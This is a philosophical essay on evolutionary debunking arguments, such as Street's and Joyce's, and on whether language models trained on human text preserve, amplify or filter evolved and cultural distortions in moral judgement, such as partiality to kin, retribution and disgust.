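# Do Language Models Inherit the Distortions That Evolution and Culture Left in Human Moral Judgement?

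## The evolutionary debunking argument and how language models learn moral judgements

An evolutionary debunking argument is an argument that some group of beliefs lacks justification because natural selection shaped them without tracking their truth. A process tracks the truth about a subject if the beliefs it produces depend, in the right way, on what is true. Eyesight does this fairly well for the position of nearby objects. Philosophers developed debunking arguments with human beings in mind and have aimed them mainly at moral beliefs. People increasingly consult large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for moral judgement, as *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) observes. Debunking arguments are harder to apply to these models, which have no evolutionary history themselves but learn from text written by people, who do.

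Suppose someone asks a language model whether parents owe more to their own child than to a stranger's child, and the model says they do. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) asks models a similar question. They must give a number from 1 to 7 in response to the statement that people should care equally about everyone on the planet and should not favour those close to them. The model in the example got its answer from human writing, so explaining the answer requires explaining why people hold that view.

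Biology offers a partial explanation. A disposition to help relatives can spread because relatives carry copies of the same genes, a process that biologists call kin selection. Hamilton's rule, as *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a set of lecture notes on metaethics, presents it, gives the condition under which selection favours an act of help:

*rB* > *C*

Here *B* is the benefit to the recipient, *C* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a parent and child *r* is one half, so selection favours a sacrifice when the child gains more than twice what the parent loses. For an unrelated child *r* is close to zero, so hardly any benefit is large enough. Ancestors who felt a stronger pull towards their own offspring would have left more descendants, who would tend to feel the same pull and judge that parents have a special duty to their children,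 whether or not they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* raises this possibility, but adds that an evolved tendency to favour kin may explain the belief only in part, and may have worked through culture, by encouraging "family first" norms that people then learn.

If that tendency distorts human judgement, training a model on human text might preserve, strengthen or weaken the distortion. Which of these happens affects how far anyone should trust the model's moral judgements about parents, and perhaps about anything else in ethics.

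### The premises

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the form that most later discussion uses. Applied to the belief about parents, it runs:

1. *Causal premise.* Natural selection explains why people believe that parents owe more to their own child than to a stranger's.
2. *Epistemic premise.* Natural selection does not track moral truth.
3. *Conclusion.* So people are not justified in believing that parents owe more to their own child than to a stranger's.

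This pattern also applies to beliefs that don't come from evolution. A belief chosen by flipping a coin is unjustified, because the coin has no connection with the truth. Kahane's other example is a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and would think so even if he did the opposite.

The causal premise is a strong claim. Every belief has some causes that are irrelevant to its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been more musically talented, but that doesn't discredit relativity. According to Kahane, the debunker has to show that the off-track process leaves no room for another process that does track the truth. The debunker also has to rule out the possibility that someone first came to the belief for bad reasons but now holds it for good ones. Kahane concedes that existing evolutionary explanations fall far short of this standard, and *Evolutionary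 Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the specific hypotheses of the two leading debunkers, Sharon Street and Richard Joyce. But Kahane argues that the particular explanation matters less than it seems to. If a moral disposition came from random genetic drift instead of adaptation, its origin would be even more like the coin flip.

*The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* points out that the epistemic premise does not follow from the causal one. Even if moral beliefs evolved because they were useful, they may not have evolved regardless of their truth. Mathematical judgements presumably evolved because they were useful too, and they may have been useful because they were true. The debunker needs the further claim that moral judgements would have helped our ancestors to reproduce *even if they had been false*.

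Many debunkers target moral realism. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, defines it as the view that moral language is literal, that moral claims express beliefs, that at least some of them are true, and that their truth does not depend on minds or language. For a realist, whether parents owe more to their own children does not depend on what anyone thinks, even after long reflection. Kahane argues that debunking presupposes something close to realism, since without a moral truth independent of our attitudes there would be nothing for our evolved judgements to get wrong. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, thinks the argument requires only that moral judgements are the sort of thing that can be justified.

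### Unjustified, but perhaps true

Joyce's best-known illustration, which Sinclair quotes from a 2006 book, involves two pills. One makes anyone who takes it believe that Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo, and the other makes them believe that he lost. You have gone through life believing that he lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the "Napoleon lost" pill.

Napoleon did lose, so your belief is true. The discovery should still shake your confidence, because you now know that you would hold the belief whatever had happened at Waterloo. Joyce says it puts the belief "on the dubious list". Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater, meaning that it removes the support for a belief without giving any reason to think the belief false. For example, debunking the view that parents owe more to their own children does not show that they owe all children the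 same.

A belief about Napoleon is easy to check in a history book, but moral beliefs are harder to check this way. Some rest on more basic moral beliefs, but Kahane notes that reasons eventually run out and people fall back on intuition. If the debunker has explained away the intuition, there may be nothing else to check the belief against.

Moving from "unjustified" to "false" requires another argument. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* shows this with a second example of Joyce's, in which John is paranoid and would think Sally was out to get him whatever she did. His paranoia makes his judgement worthless as evidence, but to conclude that the judgement is probably false, we would need to know independently that people like Sally are seldom out to get anyone. Joyce tries to supply the moral equivalent, a reason to think that moral demands are unlikely to exist. The lecture notes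 object that this reason, if sound, would establish the result without appealing to evolution. In *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, Joyce (2013) himself describes the most promising debunking argument as a modest one, which shifts the burden of proof in support of a conclusion about justification.

### Street's dilemma and Joyce's dispensability

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from what people value. She lists six judgements that turn up across cultures and periods, among them that we have greater obligations to our own children than to complete strangers, and that a good turn deserves one in return. She contrasts these with their opposites, such as a greater obligation to strangers than to one's own children. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants, and those are not the values we find. She thinks natural selection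 shaped our judgements indirectly, by acting on inherited motivational tendencies, of a sort that chimpanzees seem to share, which later pushed reflective human judgement in certain directions. She calls her evolutionary claims speculative, and her philosophical argument concerns what follows if they are roughly right.

Realists now have to say how this pressure relates to the moral truths they believe in, and Street thinks both available answers fail.

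Suppose first that realists deny any relation between natural selection and moral truth. Then selection has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with that truth, and relying on them is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tide determine the boat's course. We would arrive only by luck. A realist may reply that we can correct our values through reflection. Street answers that people can assess some of their moral judgements only by using others, so if all of them are contaminated, reflection relies on contaminated judgements too.

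The alternative is to assert a relation and hold that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with another, the adaptive link account. On the adaptive link account, the judgement that parents have special duties to their children spread because it got parents to feed and guard them. It linked a circumstance to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. Street prefers this account because it is simpler, since it doesn't need independent moral truths, and because it is clearer and better explains why people make these judgements and not others.

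She finds it implausible that everybody's values are groundless, and she rejects realism because she thinks it leads to that conclusion. On her own view, moral truth depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

Joyce argues instead from what philosophers call explanatory dispensability. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking and Dispensability*, quotes his contention that an account of where moral beliefs come from "nowhere…presupposes their truth". To explain why our ancestors evolved the capacity to form beliefs about boulders, we have to mention boulders, because the capacity was useful for locating real ones. To explain the moral sense, Joyce thinks, we only have to mention its effects on cooperation. If the best explanation of moral belief doesn't involve moral truth, we have no grounds for either holding or rejecting the belief. Unlike Street, he accepts this result, and suggests that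 people might go on using moral talk as a helpful fiction.

Street and Joyce also explain different things. Street explains why people favour particular verdicts, such as that parents owe more to their own child. Joyce's main concern is why people have moral concepts at all, including the concept of an obligation that binds people whatever they want. He illustrates this with another imagined pill, which makes people form beliefs about Napoleon, while their surroundings determine at random which beliefs they form. A language model could pick up either the verdicts or the concepts from human writing. It might drop the verdict about parents and still frame every answer in terms of what people owe.

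### Global and local debunking

Street and Joyce offer global arguments, which target all moral beliefs (in Street's case, all beliefs about value). Local arguments target a particular group of moral beliefs. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene, for instance, have tried to discredit certain intuitions that count against utilitarianism, and *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* mentions debunkers who target the belief in special duties that the parent case involves.

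Kahane doubts that anyone can confine a debunking argument to particular moral beliefs, though such local arguments look more manageable. If evolution discredits the extra concern we feel for our own children, we could respond by extending the same concern to every child or by caring about none of them. The evolutionary evidence gives no reason to prefer the first response, since selection also explains why people think they ought to help anyone. Kahane compares that response to advice for a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells him that his own grass is nothing special and that he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, following this advice would be no improvement.

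Kelly, in *Moral Cheesecake, Evolved Psychology, and the Debunking Impulse*, is more hopeful about selective arguments. He treats moral psychology as a collection of mechanisms with separate histories, some more trustworthy than others. Kahane similarly allows that if evolution influenced some beliefs more than others, and we can roughly tell which, our confidence in each should fall only in proportion to that influence. This selective version of the argument is the most useful for studying language models because it lets a researcher examine one suspected distortion at a time.

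### How human judgement gets into a model

Developers build a language model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they repeatedly adjust the model so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any piece of writing, such as a half-finished advice column. The training text includes human moral judgements, found in novels, sermons, court rulings and forum arguments about inheritance, and no one needs to label these judgements right or wrong. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports earlier work in which researchers could identify broad categories of moral concern from a model's internal activity, and takes this to suggest that moral abstractions can arise without explicit moral teaching.

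Post-training then shapes how the model answers. There are three further points of entry here:

- Written demonstrations. People write examples of good answers, or pick them out, and the developer trains the model to produce similar ones.
- Ratings. People compare answers and say which they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Sometimes another model does the rating, having itself learned from human text.
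- Written principles. The developer sets down rules or values in plain language, and a model uses them to criticise, revise or rate answers.

So the answer about parents might come from millions of pages in which people took the duty for granted, or from a few hundred raters who preferred that answer. Researchers can sometimes tell which. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced a different kind of statement, the standard denial that a model is conscious. She found that this denial was almost absent from the text models first learn from but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that came later. Her result shows that a model's stock answer need not reflect what most people wrote. It does not tell us where models' moral verdicts come from, because she studied what models state about themselves.

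### The causal premise for a model

For a human being, the causal premise links selection to belief. For a model it needs two links:

1. Human writing and human approval explain why the model gives the verdict that parents owe more to their own child.
2. Natural selection explains why people wrote and approved of it.

The epistemic premise stays the same, but the debunker now has more to show. Kahane's requirement applies to the whole chain leading to the model's verdict, so the debunker must show that no step makes the verdict track the truth again. Training on prediction does not obviously do this, since it rewards matching the text whether the text is right or wrong, and training on ratings rewards whatever raters like. But the text also contains centuries of argument against favouring one's own, and a model learns from that too. It is a separate question whether doubt about the source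 of a belief applies at all to someone who acquired the belief second-hand.

An inherited distortion is a systematic departure of human moral judgement from moral truth, if moral truth exists, that reaches a model through its training data. What happens along the chain depends on what training does to such a distortion. For example, parents might in fact owe their own children nothing extra, even though 70 in every 100 people think they do.

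*Preservation* means that the distortion stays about as strong. If we ask the model the question in 100 separate conversations, it answers in about 70 of them that parents owe more to their own children.

*Amplification* means that the distortion grows stronger or more uniform, as when the model gives that answer 95 times. Cheung, Maier and Lieder claim a real case in the title of their paper, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. *OMIT the Action* (2026) cites the paper in its study of omission bias, the tendency to prefer inaction to action even when that means accepting an outcome one would otherwise reject.

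*Filtering* means that training reduces the distortion, so that the model says so only 40 times.

Filtering is the hardest of these to recognise. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares how people and models respond when the details of a moral scenario change. People's judgements shift a good deal when someone breaks the law for a parent rather than a stranger, while many models' judgements shift less, or inconsistently. This is filtering if favouring one's family is a mistake, but if family ties create duties, the models have lost something that people had right. The cause may also have little to do with morality. When a scenario contains an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger, changing the circumstances affects people's judgements a great deal and models' judgements hardly at all. The paper suggests that this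 is because post-training rewards following instructions.

Steadier answers also do not show that a distortion has gone. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a model argued moral dilemmas, compared its own arguments in pairs for quality, and received a reward based on the results. The training made the model more decisive, but the paper concludes that consistency can increase without any improvement in the moral judgement it is supposed to indicate. If a model went from favouring one's own child in 70 answers out of 100 to doing so in all 100, it would be perfectly consistent but, on the assumption above, wrong every time.

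## Which human moral judgements evolution and culture may have distorted

Checking whether training has preserved, amplified or filtered a distortion requires first specifying the distortion. The main candidates in human moral judgement are partiality to kin, to one's own group and to one's own species, as well as retribution, condemnation based on disgust, and omission bias.

Calling any of these a distortion assumes a moral standard, and biology does not supply one. Peter Singer regards much partiality as a mistake, while someone who thinks family ties create duties would call it a mistake to ignore them. Research can establish that people have a tendency, and can sometimes suggest where it came from, but this does not by itself settle whether the tendency leads them away from moral truth.

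### Innate biases

Natural selection might make some moral beliefs easier to acquire without fixing their content. In *The evolution of moral belief*, Dale (2022) defends a version of this idea, the philosopher Sripada's innate biases model. According to the model, people have a capacity to acquire norms of any kind, from a ban on incest to a rule about which way to skate round a rink. They also have inborn biases, mostly emotional, that make them more likely to adopt some norms than others.

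Dale, Street and Joyce differ on how evolution shaped the belief that parents owe more to their own child than to a stranger's. In Dale's model, people feel warmly towards their relatives, which makes norms that favour family more appealing, and culture then supplies details such as whether the duty extends to cousins. On this account, nobody is born with the belief itself or anything close to it. Street thinks evolution gave people something closer to the belief, so that they experience a relative's need as calling for their help. Joyce thinks it gave them a specialised moral sense.

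Dale doubts both accounts. If certain situations called for the same response in everyone, norms should be more alike than they are, yet some societies prohibit almost all harm while others permit harm to outsiders, or to women and disabled people within the group. Against Joyce, he cites studies in which cultures differed over which rules were moral and which were conventions. People in India treated food and clothing as moral matters, and Americans mostly did not. Dale adds that natural selection tends to favour the mechanism that works with the fewest resources, and a simple feeling needs fewer than a moral faculty.

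A more sceptical view is that evolution gave people only a general capacity for moral judgement, and that children absorb whatever norms surround them. If so, a society that put strangers before kin could pass on its values as easily as one that put kin first. Dale's model predicts instead that a society that put strangers first would struggle to maintain its norms.

If Dale is right, the debunker can claim only that natural selection explains most moral beliefs to a significant extent, not that it explains them all. He concedes that this may help the debunker's opponents, because other influences would also have shaped even our most basic moral attitudes, and reflection might have something sound to build on. If evolution instead gave us only the capacity, selection explains why people have norms but not why they have any particular one. A debunker could still attack the belief about parents,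 but would have to show that the cultural process behind it failed to track the truth.

Dale infers an inborn bias when nearly all cultures have norms on some theme but differ over the details. He accepts that if one society had taboos about food and sex while another had taboos about the colour teal and the angle of one's feet, and most societies differed this much, there would be no reason to believe in inborn biases about food or sex.

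A theme can be universal without being instinctive. Every known culture uses fire, as Dale acknowledges, and nobody infers an instinct for it. The philosophers Levy and Levy suggest that norms against harm may similarly be a useful practice that one society after another has discovered, like covering one's head in the sun. Dale replies that harming others often benefits people in the short run, so people reasoning on their own would not reliably arrive at the norm. That is a fair point about individuals, but groups can also work things out together, and some experiments suggest that they do.

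### Evidence from 60 societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, which predicts that seven kinds of cooperative behaviour will count as morally good everywhere. The researchers searched an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' written accounts of societies they have lived in, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics in 60 societies from six world regions. Two of them coded every paragraph for whether it presented each behaviour as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

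| Behaviour | Paragraphs presenting it as good | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 |

Of the 962 moral evaluations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, some of whom admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of anyone.

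The result is strong evidence against the claim that morality varies without limit, but weaker evidence about how much people value these things. The coders treated the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a sign of approval, which biases the count towards positive judgements. Curry and colleagues also could not measure how strongly a society held a value, or which value took priority when two conflicted, and partiality is largely a matter of which value takes priority.

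The study also does not show that evolution is responsible. The theory allows both biological and cultural solutions. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom complains that the theory does not specify what is innate and what people learn.

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to the whole archive, adding 196 societies. They listed English words and phrases associated with each of the seven values and had a computer count them, instead of reading each paragraph. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor variations by region and by how people got their food. The computer's results matched the earlier coding well enough that they considered the method sound. This check is useful but not independent, because Curry worked on both studies and both used the same archive.

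### Partiality to kin and to one's group

Of the candidate distortions, partiality to relatives has the clearest evolutionary explanation, which is kin selection. There is also good evidence that people everywhere value helping their families. Besides the 47 societies in their own survey, Curry and colleagues cite earlier work on foragers in which all ten societies favoured altruism towards kin.

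But people can approve of helping relatives without believing that relatives should come first. The coding scheme counted favouring one's family over others, but it also counted being a loving mother and caring for a frail relative, which someone who believes in impartiality could approve of. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, notes that many societies, including all nomadic foragers, have norms against some kinds of favouritism towards family.

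Cofnas also sees two gaps between the instinct and the moral belief. People cannot detect shared genes directly, so natural selection could only give them an instinct to favour those who showed the usual signs of being relatives, such as growing up in the same home. Yet many people think they owe more to a cousin they have hardly met than to a classmate they grew up with. Cofnas calls this mismatch the representation problem, a name he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams.

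The other gap is the moralization problem. A strong desire does not automatically produce a moral rule that others should act on the same desire. My parental instinct concerns my own children, and if I had my way, other people would favour my children over theirs, but the moral belief is that *everyone* should favour their own.

These gaps are less of a problem for Dale's model than for Street's, because Dale's requires only that a feeling make a norm more attractive. It still doesn't explain how private affection becomes a public rule. Other explanations don't depend on instinct. Children learn early that families look after their own, and a division of labour in which parents care for their own children may work well. Or the duty may be real, in which case affection helps people see it.

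Favouring one's own group has a similar standing. Members of a stable coalition can hunt, fight and share risks more successfully than people on their own, so selection may have favoured those who stuck with their allies. Curry and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which loyalty to the local community was moderate or higher in 77 of 83 societies, loyalty to the wider society in 60 of 84, and loyalty within ethnic groups in only 45 of 86. The drop suggests that human nature doesn't fix the size of the favoured group.

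This fits Dale's proposal that people have an innate bias against harming members of their group, while culture determines who belongs. In some societies only other clans are outsiders, while modern liberal morality is meant to include everyone on earth. But learning could produce the same pattern, and loyalty to people who have taken risks for you may be a duty like any other. As with kin, a society can praise helping the group without holding that outsiders matter less.

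### Favour for one's own species

Few people think that a pig's life matters as much as a human being's. The usual evolutionary explanation extends the one for groups. Our ancestors cooperated with one another, while other animals were mostly food, danger or competition, so selection did little to favour concern for them.

The cross-cultural surveys are little help in testing this, because none of Curry's seven behaviours concerns animals. The variation that does exist suggests that culture plays a large role. Dale observes that modern liberal morality counts some animals as members of the group. In another comment on Curry and colleagues, the psychologists Smith and Kurzban claim that the norm in India against killing or eating cows has led to overgrazing and to starvation among people and cattle. If they are right, a norm protecting animals can persist even when it seriously harms people.

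There is also a reasonable argument that the preference for humans is not a bias. Humans can usually make plans, form long relationships and dread their own deaths, and many philosophers think these capacities make a life matter more morally. But this argument would justify favouring any creature with those capacities, whatever its species. Someone who favours every human over other animals, including humans whose mental capacities are no greater than a pig's, needs a different reason.

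### Retribution

People often think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even when the punishment would do nobody any good. In the evolutionary explanation, cheats can exploit cooperation by taking its benefits without contributing. People can protect themselves by cooperating with those who cooperate and retaliating against those who cheat. The desire to retaliate might then have spread because it deterred cheats, although the person who feels it wants only to see the cheat suffer.

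Curry and colleagues count 43 societies that value reciprocity, but their category includes revenge as well as returning favours and forgiving people who apologise, so the count does not show how many value revenge. The earlier surveys they cite are more informative. Taking revenge was prescribed in 48 of 80 societies. In a sample of 168 societies, vengeance by a victim's kin was legitimate in 90 and a moral imperative in 38.

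Revenge is common but not a universal duty. Curry and his co-authors had the impression that people in some societies felt an overwhelming obligation to seek revenge, while in others the wish to preserve group solidarity outweighed that obligation. An innate bias could produce this pattern, but so could circumstances, since a feud may be the only protection for people without courts or police.

A defender of punishment can also accept the evolutionary explanation of our urge to punish. If punishment is justified because it deters, then the urge evolved because of the same effect that justifies punishment. The explanation casts doubt only on the further belief that wrongdoers ought to suffer whatever the consequences.

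### Disgust

Disgust keeps people away from rotten food, bodily waste and disease. Bloom thinks that much sexual morality is a biological accident, in which people mistake this evolved reaction for a perception that something is wrong. If he is right, disgust is a strong candidate for a distortion, because people would be feeling it towards things it did not evolve to protect them from. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the cooperation theory for neglecting disgust. Bloom makes a similar point with the case of a man caught having sex with a pig, which outrages people for reasons that have little to do with whether he is a good cooperator.

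The most detailed evidence concerns incest. Children in Israeli kibbutzim, or collective villages, grew up in mixed groups with unrelated peers. Nobody told them that relationships within the group were forbidden, yet Dale reports that many studies found no such relationships. He thinks an innate aversion to sex with childhood companions, who would normally be siblings, misfired in these children, and that the same aversion helps to explain why almost every recorded society has a norm against incest.

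Cofnas rejects the last step. People feel the aversion towards those they grew up with, but the taboo concerns siblings, and it applies to everyone's behaviour, not only one's own. One could reply that people who feel the aversion explain it using the obvious category, "my sister", and build the taboo from that. Cofnas answers that "sister" may be obvious only because societies already had rules about how brothers and sisters should behave. He thinks another explanation avoids both problems, which is that people noticed the harm to children whose parents were close relatives. If so, the taboo began with an accurate observation.

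Food taboos raise the same difficulty. Dale cites Fessler and Navarrete's study of 78 cultures, in which meat was by far the food most likely to be taboo. He attributes this to an innate bias, since meat is unusually likely to carry disease. He argues that disgust at rotten food would not single out meat, because all rotten food is disgusting. But if meat really is more dangerous, people could also have learned from experience to be wary of it.

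Other researchers trace moral judgements about sex to beliefs about harm, including harm to oneself. The case against a disgust-based judgement is therefore strongest when people still condemn an act even though nobody can point to a harm.

### Omission bias

Smith and Kurzban, commenting on Curry and colleagues, use the best-known example of omission bias, the trolley problem, in which people often judge it impermissible to kill one person to save five. They also describe an experiment in which people said they would be more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, but judged the two acts equally impermissible.

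Trolley cases are imperfect evidence of omission bias. Many people who refuse to push a man in front of a trolley would divert it towards him with a switch. Both actions trade one life for five, so a general preference for inaction can't explain the difference. A better test would compare people's judgements of the same harm when it results from an action and when it results from a failure to act.

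The evolutionary origin of omission bias is disputed. One hypothesis is that harmful acts are easier to observe and to blame on someone than failures to act, so people who preferred omissions escaped punishment more often. Another is that children learn a sensible rule against hurting people and go on applying it where it does more harm than good. Many philosophers think the distinction between acts and omissions is sound, and that killing is worse than letting someone die. Anyone who wants to debunk the bias as a product of natural selection has to settle these questions, though experimenters can measure it in people and in language models without doing so.

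### What culture adds

Culture can distort moral judgement independently of biology. Standard models of cultural evolution assume that norms spread as people choose whom to copy, often someone successful or prestigious. Some men, for example, shaved their heads because the basketball player Michael Jordan did. Cofnas objects that these models omit power, because a ruler can impose a norm on people who would never have chosen to adopt it.

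Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, Cofnas argues that power shaped norms long before there were kings, because majority coalitions controlled early human bands and deliberately made and enforced rules for the common good. As evidence that groups can do this, he cites experiments by Ostrom and colleagues in which players drew on a shared resource that they could easily overuse. In two of the experiments, players could talk and agree on penalties before they began. They quickly settled on a plan and a way to punish anyone who broke it, and earned about 95 per cent of the maximum. Of four groups that had already played ten rounds without penalties, only two adopted them.

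These experiments were small and used modern subjects, so they show that such planning is possible but can't show whether it happened in the Stone Age. They still weaken the case that punishing cheats is an evolved urge, because people can also decide to do it after discussion.

Where a minority holds power, its interests may shape the norms instead. Self-interest affects moral opinion even between equals. Smith and Kurzban describe a game in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Cofnas argues that evolution influences morality mainly by shaping what people want, and that the balance of power between factions largely determines whose wants become rules. A norm that favours a ruling class could then enter the written record even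 if no evolved bias produced it.

Culture may also correct evolved biases. Norms against nepotism restrain partiality to kin, and many societies have extended moral concern well beyond the clan. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that the best explanation for the spread of liberal values across cultures is that people have come to recognise moral truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar explanation for the belief in equal human dignity, which people may hold because they have grasped that it is true.

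Cofnas thinks other causes are enough to explain the convergence on liberalism. Liberal values serve the interests of large numbers of people, and members of a society find it easier to empathise with others as it becomes richer and less violent. Because empathy is itself a product of evolution, he denies that this process tracks moral truth, and he concludes that the convergence supports neither realism nor anti-realism. His explanation is still compatible with culture weakening an evolved partiality, but whether that counts as a correction depends on the moral standard used to judge it.

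### From what people believe to what they write

A language model learns from what people have written, which is a skewed sample of what they believe. For most of history few people could write, and those who could were more likely to be priests, officials or scholars than farmers. Far more people publish today, but a small minority of them write much of what appears online. English also makes up a much larger share of the text developers collect than of the world's speech.

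The ethnographic archive has this problem on a small scale. Outsiders wrote much of it, over three centuries, about people who mostly did not write about themselves. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43), which suggests that some societies held values that the archive did not record. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and cooperation in 15 cultures, warns that databases built from such sources have systematic gaps and do not sample cultures representatively.

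People also choose which of their judgements to publish. Cofnas's example is the rule against sitting right next to a stranger when other seats are free, which almost everyone follows but almost nobody states until somebody breaks it. Similarly, most people may find partiality to their own children so obvious that they seldom defend it, while people who reject it write books arguing against it. On other subjects, people may conceal a view because they expect criticism, or exaggerate it to win approval.

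A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a share *p* of people hold a view, and they write about it *w* times as often as those who reject it. The view's share of the written judgements is then

*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose 70 per cent of people think that parents owe more to their own children than to other people's. If they write about the question twice as often as those who disagree, 82 per cent of the writing on it will express their view. If they write half as often, 54 per cent will. A model that reproduced the text exactly would seem to amplify the public's view in the first case and filter it in the second, although training had changed nothing.

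## Whether doubt about the source of a belief passes to those who learn it from others

Even a model that reproduced human moral opinion exactly would have learned it from people. A debunking argument about human moral beliefs therefore applies to the model only if doubt about the source of a belief passes to those who learn it from others. An extension of Joyce's Napoleon example shows how this can happen.

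Suppose somebody slips the "Napoleon lost" pill to everyone in a village near Waterloo, and the villagers then write a guidebook to the battlefield. A visitor who hasn't taken the pill reads in the guidebook that Napoleon lost, and believes it. Later she learns that the villagers were given the pill.

The visitor should stop relying on the guidebook for the outcome of the battle, even though there is nothing wrong with her mind and Napoleon did lose, because the villagers would have written the same thing if he had won. The discovery is an undercutting defeater for her as well as for them. Buying four more guidebooks would not help if other villagers wrote those. But she has no new reason to doubt the book's bus times, since the pill affected only beliefs about who won.

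Evidence that does not come from the villagers, such as a French officer's letter describing the retreat, would restore her belief. So would a check on the authors. For example, the publisher might have hired a historian from elsewhere who compared the manuscript with army records and would have corrected any mistake. The pill would then no longer matter, because a false sentence about the outcome would not have reached print.

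People whose thinking may be distorted need someone unaffected to check their beliefs. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, discusses a hypothetical pill that ruins the thinking of 95 per cent of those who take it. Anton is immune and Bert is not, but both vividly remember a scientist telling them, before they took it, that they were immune. Bert's memory is false, and neither man can tell whether he is the immune one. Klenk concludes that people who did not take the pill should decide which beliefs to trust.

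Like the visitor, a language model took no pill. But the visitor can leave the village and look for the officer's letter, whereas almost everything a model learns about morality comes from people with the same evolutionary history. It is also unclear what the moral counterpart of the letter would be. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, a philosopher's summary of a dissertation on debunking, contrasts moral judgement with eyesight. We can support our trust in perception by pointing to successful predictions, but we have no obvious independent confirmation that our moral faculties are reliable.

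### Whether a hearer can know what the speaker does not

The guidebook example suggests that a reader's justification depends on the authors'. Many philosophers of testimony, the study of how we learn from what others tell us, accept a general principle of this kind. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, quote a version that covers both knowledge and justification:

*A hearer knows, or justifiably believes, that p on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows, or justifiably believes, that p.*

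On the transmission view, speakers cannot give hearers a justification they lack themselves. In *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, Graham and Bachman (2019) compare a hearer who relies on such a speaker to someone who relies on a friend to pay a bar tab when the friend is just as broke. If the view is right, an argument that debunks a speaker's justification also removes any justification hearers would have got from that speaker. For example, writers who have no justification for thinking that parents owe more to their own child cannot give a model any justification for thinking so.

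The main rival view comes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who thinks that hearers learn from a speaker's words and not from the speaker's beliefs. In her best-known case, a creationist teaches evolution to a class of nine-year-olds. The teacher prepares accurate notes from good sources because she thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. The children come to know that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although their teacher does not believe it and so does not know it. Lackey thinks they can learn this from her because her statements are reliable.

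Another of Lackey's cases is closer to debunking. A surgeon falsely tells Millicent that an implant has disrupted her vision. She has good reason to believe him, but she goes on trusting her eyes. She sees a badger in a field and tells her friend Bradley, who has heard nothing about the surgeon. Millicent's reason for doubt prevents her from knowing that the badger is there, but Lackey argues that Bradley comes to know it from what Millicent tells him.

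A speaker's doubt therefore does not always pass to the hearer. This is of limited use in defending a model's moral judgements, because Millicent's eyes were working, whereas the pill produced the villagers' belief regardless of the facts. Bradley also lacks Millicent's reason for doubt only because nobody has told him what the surgeon said. A person who consults a model after reading Street or Joyce has already been given the corresponding reason for doubt.

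On Lackey's view, one error can also correct another. In a third case, Bertha has a brain injury that makes her lie about the animals she sees. A surgeon who cannot repair the damage adds to it, so that whenever Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and says it is a deer. Her reports are now accurate, although she believes none of them. Training could similarly correct a model by exactly offsetting a human bias. But a developer would need to know the direction and size of the moral error, just as the surgeon had to know which animals Bertha was getting wrong.

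Defenders of transmission usually respond by weakening their principle. Paul Faulkner says that the creationist teacher passes on what biologists know, so only someone earlier in the chain needs to know it. Carter and Nickel answer with a case in which three devout physicists detect a particle that their religion rules out. One publishes the result and the other two confirm it, all without believing it, and a teacher then passes it on to her class. The students seem to learn that the particle exists, though nobody before them knew it. Horvath suggests a weaker requirement, that the first speaker have *access* to some source of knowledge other than testimony, as the physicists do through their instruments.

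This dispute makes little difference to global debunking. No villager knows who won, has evidence of who won, or writes reliably about it, so the visitor fails every test, including Lackey's. If natural selection has left all human moral belief unconnected with moral truth, a language model also fails every test. The creationist's pupils learn something because biologists examined fossils, but the debunker objects that nobody has examined comparable evidence about morality.

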